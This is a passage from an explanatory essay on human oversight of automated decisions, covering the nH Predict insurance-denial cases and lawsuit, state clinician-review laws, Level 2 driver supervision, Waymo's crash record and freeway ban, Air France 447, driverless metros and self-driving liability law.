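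The European insurance supervisor, EIOPA, issued an opinion on AI in August 2025. It expects insurers to take responsibility for the AI they use, including systems bought from other companies, and to match their controls to the risk. If an insurer cannot fully explain a model's results, EIOPA expects it to compensate with other safeguards, such as closer human oversight. But reviewers will find it hardest to catch errors in models they can't understand.

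An actuary's signature on such a model can still have value even if she hasn't checked everything herself. Actuaries have long relied on mortality tables and software that other people produced, and signing has meant that they examined the important assumptions and were prepared to defend them. A colleague can read a written assumption, such as "death rates will fall by 1 percent a year", and disagree. But a complex model may have absorbed a similar assumption from its data without anyone writing it down, and then the actuary has to discover it by changing the inputs and seeing what happens.

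Whether such tests are enough depends on how soon the results come in. A car insurer that sets prices with an opaque model can compare its predictions with thousands of claims within a year or two, so its actuary can vouch for the model's record without understanding every step. An annuity provider might have to wait ten years for even weak evidence. An actuary's approval of an opaque model is therefore a meaningful assurance in car insurance but a much weaker one in pensions, where the actuary would do better to insist on a simpler model whose assumptions other people can challenge.

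The actuary can also refuse to sign, and regulators would notice, which gives her an advantage over the hurried pharmacist in the earlier examples. Without that power, she would risk becoming a "moral crumple zone", a person who is blamed for the failures of an automated system she had little control over.

### Frances Walter's 16.6 days

The people who decide individual insurance claims often have much less independence. In a series for the medical news site STAT, Ross and Herman (2023) investigated nH Predict, a program that estimates how long older patients will need to stay in a nursing home after leaving hospital. Its maker, naviHealth, manages such care for insurers offering Medicare Advantage plans. These plans are a private alternative to Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older people.

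A naviHealth employee enters a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical abilities. The program compares her with similar patients in a database of six million, then predicts the length of her stay and a discharge date.

Frances Walter, an 85-year-old from Wisconsin, had shattered her left shoulder and was allergic to pain medicine. The program predicted that she would be ready to leave in 16.6 days. On the 17th day, her insurer, Security Health Plan, stopped paying. She lived alone, and according to her medical notes from June 2019, she was in extreme pain and could not dress, use the toilet or push a walking frame without help.

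A person had reviewed Walter's case. Two days before the insurer issued the denial, one of naviHealth's medical directors cited the 16.6-day prediction when asserting that she had recovered enough for her cover to end. More than a year later, a federal judge called the decision "at best, speculative" and found that the insurer owed her for more than three weeks of treatment. Walter, who died shortly before Christmas 2022, had to spend her life savings and enrol in Medicaid, the public insurance for people with little money, while she fought the denial.

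Dolores Millam, another Wisconsin patient, had a broken leg, and her doctor had told her to keep her weight off it for at least six weeks. The program predicted a nursing home stay of 15 days. Her insurer, UnitedHealthcare, stopped paying a few days after the predicted end of her stay, when staff still needed a hoist to move her. She lost two appeals, including one to an outside reviewer, before a judge ordered the insurer to pay in full. By then she had spent nearly three months in the nursing home and had a bill of almost $40,000.

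The doctor's order was the kind of fact that should make a person override a formula, and so was a prescription for intravenous antibiotics, which Medicare counts as skilled care. A nursing-home association told a Senate inquiry about a patient who needed 16 more days of intravenous medicine when the predicted stay of 13.2 days ended. Ross and Herman found that naviHealth staff had complained about similar denials in 2021. A supervisor told the staff that one doctor who kept rejecting their recommendations "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing".

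### Targets tied to the prediction

UnitedHealth Group, the largest American health insurer, bought naviHealth for about $2.5 billion in May 2020, a year after Walter's stay. Former employees told Ross and Herman that after the purchase they lost much of their freedom to disagree with the program. In 2022 the company set case managers a target of keeping stays within 3 percent of the length the program predicted, and in 2023 it cut this to less than 1 percent.

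The target applied to a case manager's patients as a group. If the program allotted ten patients a total of 100 days, they could stay for a total of 101. In principle this left room for individual differences, because a patient who recovered quickly could offset one who recovered slowly. But keeping one seriously ill patient on intravenous medicine for 16 extra days would use up the whole 1 percent allowance of about 120 patients with similar predictions, unless others left early. One case manager had 27 patients at the time of the reporting and had recently had 40.

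Amber Lynch, a former case manager, said the company fired her for missing her targets, including the one for length of stay, and for filing documents late. A training document suggested that staff ask "Why would this patient be any different?" when a nurse argued that a patient was not safe to leave. The question is reasonable for someone who sees exceptions too readily, but it is a bad one to put to a nurse who has examined the patient if the company penalises staff for accepting her answer.

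The evidence in favour of formulas gives little support to using nH Predict in this way. In the studies that Grove and colleagues pooled, researchers checked the predictions against what they were meant to predict, but NaviHealth had published no study of nH Predict's accuracy in practice. The program also estimates how long similar patients stayed, whereas coverage under Medicare's rules depends on how much skilled care a patient needs. Ziad Obermeyer, a doctor who studies bias in algorithms, told Ross and Herman that people also leave nursing homes because they run out of money or have poor insurance. A program that learns from those patients' stays will treat their departures as recoveries.

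Even an accurate average would be a poor cut-off date for coverage. If five patients need 10 days of care and five need 20, the average is 15. An insurer that stops paying for everyone on day 15 ends coverage five days too early for half of them.

Nursing homes had made good profits for decades by keeping some patients too long. This was a real problem for the program to solve, since most patients would rather be at home and longer stays increase the risk of infection. Several former employees told Ross and Herman that the program helped them understand what patients were likely to need, but they objected to managers treating its estimate as a deadline.

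### The insurer's defence and the lawsuit

UnitedHealth denies that it used nH Predict to decide what to cover. It says the program is a guide for families and nursing homes, and that medical directors make every decision to refuse care, using Medicare's criteria. It also says the 1 percent target was one of several performance measures and did not apply to any individual patient's care.

If that is right, a human was involved in every denial. But a human was also involved in Walter's denial, and the medical director cited the prediction as a reason. In the SCHUFA ruling on credit scores, the EU's highest court asked how strongly the lender had relied on the score. That seems a better question here than whether a doctor signed the denial.

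The families of two UnitedHealthcare members who had died sued UnitedHealth in 2023, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. In February 2025, federal judge John Tunheim dismissed several of their claims because federal law overrode them, but he let the claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith continue. UnitedHealth's plan documents had said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make coverage decisions, so the question is whether the company kept that promise.

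The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) shows how hard it can be for patients to find out whether an insurer used a program to decide their coverage. UnitedHealth argued that some of the plaintiffs' questions rested on the "faulty premise" that it used the program this way. The magistrate judge replied that the parties would have to argue that point later. She ordered the company to produce documents on how the program works, whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' decisions, how much money the company expected to save, and how it evaluated the staff who made recommendations about care. She did not make it disclose the program's source code, data or rules, which she did not think were relevant to a claim about a broken promise.

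The order also mentions a Senate report that found UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for this kind of care more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The timing is suspicious, but it doesn't show that the program caused the rise, since the company could have become stricter in other ways at the same time.

The plaintiffs also claim that the company knew the program had a "90% error rate", as quoted in Mealey's *Magistrate Rules On Discovery Motion In Suit Alleging Insurer Illegally Employs AI* (2026). The complaint bases this on the share of appealed denials that were reversed, and says that only about 0.2 percent of patients appeal. On those figures, 20 of every 10,000 patients refused care would appeal and 18 would win. Those appeals would show that 18 denials were wrong, but not how many of the other 9,980 were, so the true error rate could be anywhere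 from under 1 percent to almost 100 percent.

In *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026), the plaintiffs measure part of their loss as a "price premium", the amount that members overpaid for their insurance because of UnitedHealth's alleged misconduct. If the court accepts this, members could recover money because they paid for decisions by doctors and did not get them. UnitedHealth wanted to respond with a filed-rate defence, which generally prevents customers from suing over prices that regulators have approved.

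On 1 September 2026 the magistrate judge allowed the company to amend its answer, according to the court's *Scheduling Order* (2026), and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to name their experts. The court had not yet decided whether the case could proceed on behalf of all affected members or whether nH Predict had in effect made the decisions.

### Laws that require a clinician to refuse care

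Several American states have responded to such cases by requiring a clinician to make the decision. Under California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, only a licensed doctor or another qualified health professional may deny, delay or change care on the ground that it is not medically necessary. Insurers may still use software, but it must consider the patient's own medical history and circumstances and may not rely only on group data. Arizona's HB 2175, in force since July 2026, requires a medical director to review each such denial personally. The director must use independent medical judgement and may not rely solely on somebody else's recommendation.

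Both laws allow insurers to approve care automatically. Having a doctor confirm or overturn only the software's proposed denials is sensible, because the doctor then can't wrongly refuse anyone the software would have accepted.

Neither law would have helped Frances Walter much, because federal law overrides most state regulation of Medicare Advantage plans and a medical director had already reviewed her case. Similar federal rules for these plans have been in force since January 2024. An insurer may use a program to predict the length of a stay, but it may not end payment based on that prediction alone, and a clinician must reassess the patient first.

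Green's objection to bans on "solely" automated decisions applies to all these rules, since a doctor can comply by glancing at one page of notes. In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 claims in two months with the help of a computer system, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report and said the system helped it to pay doctors faster. A law that only requires a doctor to make the decision could allow such a process to continue largely unchanged.

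California's rule about individual circumstances is stronger because it gives a patient specific grounds for a complaint. But nH Predict uses a patient's own diagnosis, age and living situation, so an insurer could argue that such a program complies. Neither state's law limits how many cases a reviewer handles or bans performance targets tied to a prediction, which is where naviHealth's staff said the pressure came from.

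A ban on such targets would be the simplest improvement. Regulators could also require the clinician to record a judgement before seeing the prediction, and stop an insurer from issuing a new denial after a successful appeal unless the patient's condition has changed. Gloria Bent won two appeals over her husband Gary's care after brain surgery, but naviHealth issued a third denial within days of the second victory, and she lost that appeal. He came home with a fever and was back in hospital the next day with meningitis.

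Regulators also need to know how often denials are wrong. They cannot measure this from appeals, which cover only contested denials, but they could have independent doctors examine a random sample of all denials. If the doctors found that 30 of 300 denials were wrong, the true error rate would probably be between 7 and 14 percent.

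## Transport: cars, aircraft and trains

Someone who has to correct a car's driving may have only three seconds to do it, while a doctor reviewing an insurer's denial can take an afternoon. Transport also includes every arrangement from a lone human driver to a train with no staff on board, so it is a good field for comparing shared control with full automation.

Engineers sort cars by how much the human still does. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from IIHS, an American research institute funded by insurers, explains the main levels. A Level 2 car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must stay alert and ready to take over at any time, so the human is on the loop. In a Level 3 car, the driver only has to respond when the car signals. A Level 4 car needs no supervision under certain conditions, such as within one city.

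### Supervising a car that steers itself

Level 2 may be the weakest of these arrangements. The best-known evidence is from Volvo, where Victor, Tivesten and colleagues tested how people supervise a car that almost never needs them to intervene (*Automation Expectation Mismatch*, 2018). *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) gives more detail about the 76 drivers relevant here.

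Each driver spent 30 minutes on a Swedish test track in a Volvo that appeared to drive itself, following another car at up to 70 km/h. The researchers simulated the automation, with a safety driver in the back seat. Then the car in front suddenly changed lanes, revealing a rubbish bag or a stationary inflatable car about 60 metres ahead. The Volvo did not brake or give a warning, so the driver had about three seconds to steer or brake.

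The drivers had been told that this could happen. Sixteen got written instructions and the other 60 had classroom training. They learned that they had to watch the road continuously, as in normal driving, and step in whenever necessary, for example when there was an object in the lane. During the drive, they got reminders if they looked away too much, and 30 had to keep their hands on the wheel.

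Even so, 21 of the 76 drivers (28 percent) hit the object while looking at it. Some never touched the wheel. The crash rate was similar for the bag and the car, and requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel made no clear difference. Nearly all of those who crashed said afterwards that they had expected their own car to act.

When such a driver sees the bag, she also has to work out whether the car has detected it, which an ordinary driver doesn't have to do. The car has driven faultlessly for half an hour, so she has good reason to wait and find out. But if she waits one second, she uses up a third of her time and the car travels another 19 metres.

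All the drivers who crashed rated their trust in the car highly, but they gave these ratings afterwards, which may have affected their answers. Some drivers may also have assumed that Volvo would not let them hit anything on a test track. With only 76 drivers, the true crash rate under these conditions could be from about 19 to 39 percent. The rate in ordinary traffic could be quite different.

*Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, a simulator study, also found that people supervising a car reacted to hazards later than people driving one. In related track tests, the car was fully responsible for the driving but prompted the driver to take over before the same kind of obstacle appeared, and nobody crashed. A clear prompt seems to work much better than expecting a person to notice that the machine has failed, but the car can give one only if it detects the problem in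 time.

### How often driverless taxis crash

Driverless taxis have no supervising driver. Waymo, a sister company of Google, has the most data. Its taxis operate at Level 4, and by the end of June 2026 they had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, mostly in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles. Waymo compares their crashes with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

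| Crashes involving | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| An airbag opening in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |

The counts follow from Waymo's published percentages and differences. The intervals come from a standard calculation on those counts that ignores uncertainty in the human rate.

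Waymo's analysts built the human benchmark in four steps:

1. They took police-reported crashes and miles driven by passenger vehicles in the areas where the taxis work, leaving out freeways.
2. They gave more weight to the districts where the taxis drive most, because some parts of a city have more crashes than others.
3. They raised the human injury rate, because about 32 percent of injury crashes never reach the police.
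4. They counted crashed vehicles instead of crashes.

The last step matters because a collision between two human drivers is one crash but involves two crashed vehicles. In 2022 American drivers had 1.9 reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles. A taxi company counts every crash involving one of its cars, so comparing its rate with the lower figure would make its cars look about 1.7 times as dangerous as they are.

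The third step is easier to dispute because the 32 percent is a national estimate, and drivers in San Francisco may report crashes at a different rate. Without that step, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74 percent. Waymo didn't make this correction for serious injuries or airbag deployments, so those comparisons probably make human drivers look slightly safer than they are.

A bigger limitation is that the benchmark includes people who were drunk, exhausted or driving old cars. Waymo says nobody has good enough mileage data to isolate sober, attentive drivers. It does cite a study by the insurer Swiss Re, carried out with Waymo and covering 25 million miles. Waymo had 92 percent fewer injury claims than human drivers overall and 90 percent fewer than people driving recent models, so newer cars explain little of the difference.

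The improvement also varies by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes at junctions, compared with about 404 expected for human drivers, and 7 involving pedestrians, compared with an expected 93. The reduction was smaller for rear-end crashes, which make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes: there were 88, compared with an expected 169.

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an independent study for IIHS, helps to explain the rear-end crashes. It found that Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle in front 91 percent less often than human drivers did, but were hit from behind only 40 percent less often. Many of the remaining rear-end crashes therefore probably happen when a human driver runs into a Waymo car, although the car could contribute by braking unexpectedly.

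Teoh and colleagues used a different method from Waymo's, reading the descriptions of driverless-car crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judging whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They counted 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles. Smart Cities Dive gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, a reduction of 68 percent. Allowing only for chance, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 60 to 76 percent, and the researchers' judgements about which crashes to count add some uncertainty.

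The results varied by city, with 76 percent fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35 percent fewer in San Francisco and 4 percent more in Austin, where Waymo had driven relatively little. Still, two quite different methods both indicate that these taxis crash much less than the average driver. These findings apply only to Waymo. Its competitors do not publish their driverless mileage, so nobody outside those companies can calculate their crash rates.

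### Whether they cause fewer deaths

Waymo says it has not driven far enough to show a statistically significant difference in deaths. At the national rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would cause about three deaths over 271.3 million miles. A system exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have no deaths over that distance about 5 percent of the time, and one or none about 20 percent of the time.

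Waymo vehicles have been involved in fatal crashes. In January 2025, for example, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and one person died. The Waymo was not at fault, but a comparison with human drivers has to include such crashes because the human figures include them too.

Indirect evidence suggests that the taxis prevent deaths. They have 95 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers, so they could match the human death rate only if those crashes were far more likely to be fatal. Waymo also simulated fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, with its software replacing one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. However, Waymo designed this test itself, and a simulation includes only the dangers its designers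 thought of. It is reasonable to expect fewer deaths, but the taxis have not yet driven enough miles to prove it.

### One fault in every car

Waymo's cars have low crash rates, but they have still made mistakes that few competent drivers would make. In December 2025 the company recalled about 3,000 vehicles after several had driven past stopped school buses with flashing red lights, which warn that children may be crossing the road (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). In May 2026 Waymo paused its service in parts of Georgia and Texas because cars were driving into flooded streets.

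These mistakes appear in crash statistics only if the car hits something. A taxi could pass a hundred stopped school buses without a crash and then kill a child at the next one. Regulators therefore need to count dangerous violations as well as crashes.

Freeway roadworks have caused the most trouble. In June 2026 Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 cars because their software had failed to recognise closed ramps and construction zones. It changed the software and returned to freeways in the summer. On 5 November three of its cars drove into an active construction zone near San Francisco, and the next day another tried to get past police vehicles that were holding back traffic, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways as an "imminent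 hazard" to public safety. Waymo then suspended freeway trips in other states too.

The three cars in the construction zone show how a software fault repeats. If a self-driving car misreads a line of cones, another car with the same software will probably make the same mistake, whereas most human drivers will read the cones correctly even if the driver ahead of them didn't.

An update can also correct every car at once, often without a garage visit. In another case, a Waymo stopped for a police officer who was directing traffic, but drove on and hit a car when passing vehicles hid the officer from view. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* reports that the company began sending out a fix in mid-September.

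However, the freeway problem returned within months of the first repair. AutoSpies lists 11 incidents with closed lanes between 1 October and 9 November. Programmers can fix only what they have understood, and an update that works for one arrangement of cones may fail for another. Somebody therefore still has to test whether each update works.

Waymo pointed out that the construction incidents had caused no collisions or injuries. But its figures can't show that its cars are safe on freeways, because the human benchmark excludes freeways and the company says it has driven too few miles there. The DMV's ban applied only to freeways, where the evidence was weakest, so the cars could continue driving on the streets where it was strong.

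Headlines also depend on whether crashes are counted in total or per mile. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that accidents involving Waymo's cars in Los Angeles tripled in a year because there were many more of the cars, while their crash rate per mile fell.

### The people behind a driverless taxi

A driverless taxi still depends on people. When a Waymo encounters a confusing situation, it can send a question to a remote assistant, who looks at the scene and supplies information. For example, if a removal van is blocking a narrow street, the assistant might tell the car whether the van is about to leave. The software, not the assistant, drives the car.

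In the terms introduced at the start, most of the trip is fully automated. But if the car waits for an answer before it moves, a human is in the loop for that decision. The company's engineers are over the loop, since they decide where the cars may go and when to withdraw them. Other employees charge and clean the cars and recover them when they get stuck.

Remote assistants don't have to watch an uneventful road for hours, which was the main difficulty for the Volvo drivers. But the car's software has to detect when it needs help. If it doesn't recognise a construction zone, the car may drive in without sending a question. The assistant can also cause a violation. If a car sends a question about whether a school bus has its lights on and the assistant mistakenly answers "no", the car can pass the bus illegally as a result.

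Another weakness is that many cars may need human help at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped in the road and added to the traffic jams. The company later said that its software could handle unlit traffic lights but sometimes sent a request for a person to confirm. So many cars sent requests at once that the staff could not keep up.

Suppose each of 1,000 cars needs a minute of help every ten hours. On an ordinary day, fewer than two assistants would be busy on average. If a power cut leaves 300 cars needing help in the same minute, 20 assistants would need 15 minutes to help them all. A company that reports only its average number of requests would hide this problem.

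Waymo says an outside auditor found that its remote assistance follows the industry's best practices. Waymo's safety figures measure the cars and the remote assistants together, so they do not show how the software would perform without help. The combined result is what matters to passengers, provided the company keeps enough assistants as it adds cars.

### Air France 447

Airline pilots have shared control with machines for decades, and they have far more training than drivers. Commercial flying has become extremely safe over that time. But pilots can still struggle when they suddenly have to take over from automation, as they did before Air France Flight 447 crashed.

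On 1 June 2009 an Airbus A330 was crossing the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. The captain had gone to rest, leaving two co-pilots in the cockpit. Ice crystals blocked the tubes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot and automatic engine control disconnected because the readings no longer agreed. The flight controls switched to a mode without the usual protection against a *stall*, in which the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift.

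According to the French accident investigators' final report, published in 2012, the co-pilot at the controls then pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed from about 35,000 to 38,000 feet, slowed down and stalled. To recover, he needed to lower the nose, but he mostly kept pulling back, even though a stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds. The captain came back about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, but none of the three men worked out what was wrong. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the disconnection, killing everyone on board.

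The speed readings returned to normal within about a minute. The aircraft would probably have kept flying if the co-pilots had held the nose angle and engine power roughly steady. But they had not practised flying by hand or dealing with unreliable speed readings at that height. Automation had handled the easy flying and left them the hard part, a problem Bainbridge had warned about in 1983.

The stall warning's design also made things worse. When the measured speed fell very low, the computer treated the reading as invalid and switched the warning off. When the co-pilot lowered the nose a little, the reading became valid and the warning came back, so the correct action seemed to cause the alarm.

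The autopilot of the time couldn't continue without reliable speed readings, so somebody had to take over. This accident therefore does not show that the aircraft would have been better off without pilots. Earlier that year, everyone survived when the crew of a US Airways flight that had lost power in both engines landed on the Hudson River in New York, which nobody had programmed an autopilot to do.

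The aviation industry responded mostly by preparing pilots better. The Straits Times mentions two lessons from aviation, training pilots in how each automatic mode can fail and having them fly by hand now and then. Airlines can require this because pilots are employees who return regularly for simulator training, but a carmaker can't easily require it of everyone who buys a Level 2 car.

### One pilot at the controls

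Aircraft makers have proposed leaving one pilot at the controls during the cruise while the other rests. This would let airlines carry fewer pilots on long flights, where they now bring extra crew so that two people can always be in the cockpit. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned research into the idea and published the conclusions in 2025. The researchers could not sufficiently show that one pilot would be as safe as two in current cockpits.

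A lone pilot could fall ill, doze off or enter a wrong altitude without anyone noticing. Even a trip to the toilet would leave nobody at the controls. The resting colleague could come back, but people who have just woken up think slowly for a while, which researchers call *sleep inertia*.

The second pilot is a more useful check than the pharmacist who approves software's recommendations all day, because the pilot has her own instruments, shares the flying, and follows procedures that specify what both pilots must say and verify. But she is not completely independent of the other pilot. Flight 447 had two pilots in their seats throughout, and the same readings and alarms confused them both.

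EASA found that supporters of single-pilot flying had not shown it to be as safe as flying with two pilots, though it did not find that single-pilot flying is impossible. It turned first to studying how better cockpit technology could help two-pilot crews. Putting the burden of proof on those who want to remove a safeguard makes sense in a field that aims for less than one catastrophic failure of a critical system in a billion flight hours. The same rule would be harder to defend for taxis, because human driving kills many more people.

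### Trains without drivers

Full automation is ordinary on some railways, and their passengers rarely think much about it. Lille in northern France opened a driverless metro in 1983, and Vancouver followed within a few years. Paris has since converted its busy Line 1, which opened in 1900, to run without drivers.

Driving a train is far easier for software than driving a taxi. A train follows its rails, so the software has to control only its speed, stops and doors. A signalling system monitors the position of every train and keeps two trains from being on the same stretch of track. Many lines also have glass walls along the platform, with doors that open only when a train has stopped, so people cannot fall or wander onto the track.

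A metro train can also respond safely to almost any doubt by stopping. The trains behind it stop too, and control room staff can speak to the passengers and send someone to help. The exception is a fire in a tunnel, when it is usually better for the train to reach the next station. An aircraft cannot stop in the air, and a car that stops on a freeway may cause a crash.

Even driverless trains still have accidents. In June 2019 a driverless train in Yokohama, Japan, set off backwards from a terminus and hit the buffers, injuring 14 people. A broken wire had stopped the command to change direction from reaching the motors, and the control system did not detect this. A driver would probably have noticed the wrong direction within a second or two. Engineers could add an automatic check for the direction of travel, which would run at every departure, whereas a driver's attention can lapse.

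Engineers made metros driverless more by simplifying the surroundings than by building a clever driver. Cities could do some of this for driverless taxis, for instance by requiring roadwork crews to send taxi companies the position of every closed lane. But they can't put glass walls along every street, so taxis will still meet children, floods and police officers directing traffic by hand.

### Who answers for a driverless car

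Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a car counts as driving itself only if nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. This excludes Level 2 cars, and the person at the wheel of one remains responsible for how it drives. It would also exclude a test car like the one in the Tempe crash, whose safety operator had to watch the road.

To authorise a self-driving car, the government must be satisfied that it can travel safely and legally. The principles it uses must aim for safety at least equal to that of careful and competent human drivers, which is a stricter standard than beating the average driver. If careful drivers crash half as often as average, Waymo's 82 percent reduction in injury crashes would be a reduction of about 64 percent when compared with careful drivers. That would still be a large improvement, but it depends on the assumed crash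 rate for careful drivers, which nobody has measured well.

The Act then moves responsibility from the user to a company, the *authorised self-driving entity*. If an authorised car drives itself through a red light while Grace is sitting at the wheel, the police can't prosecute her. The authorities can instead fine the company, order it to correct the fault, or suspend or withdraw the car's authorisation. Grace still has duties unrelated to driving, such as keeping the car insured. If the car signals her to take over and she ignores it, she becomes responsible for the driving again when the allowed time runs out. A licensed operator has to oversee any taxi service that runs with nobody at the wheel.

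A separate, earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, covers compensation. The insurer pays people injured in an accident caused by a self-driving car, and can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. As under strict liability, the victim doesn't have to show that anybody was careless. The government plans to bring the full scheme under the 2024 Act into force in the second half of 2027.

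In September 2025, police in San Bruno, near San Francisco, stopped an empty Waymo after an illegal U-turn but could not write a ticket because there was no driver to give it to. New California rules now let police cite the company for its cars' traffic violations and let the DMV restrict part of a fleet's operations, according to Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026). The citation is a notice of noncompliance, which the company must pass on to the DMV.

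A fine for one illegal turn would mean little to a company of Waymo's size, so the notice is more useful as information for the DMV. If officers in ten towns report the same illegal turn, the DMV can see that the software has a fault, whereas ten tickets to ten human drivers would show only that those individuals had driven badly. The DMV can then act against the whole fleet, as it did with the freeway ban.

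The British law requires evidence of safety before a car may drive itself and makes a designated company responsible for the car afterwards. California also requires permits in advance, but each citation covers one violation and depends on an officer seeing it, and most streets have no officer watching. The cars' recordings would reveal far more violations if the law required companies to search them and report what they found.
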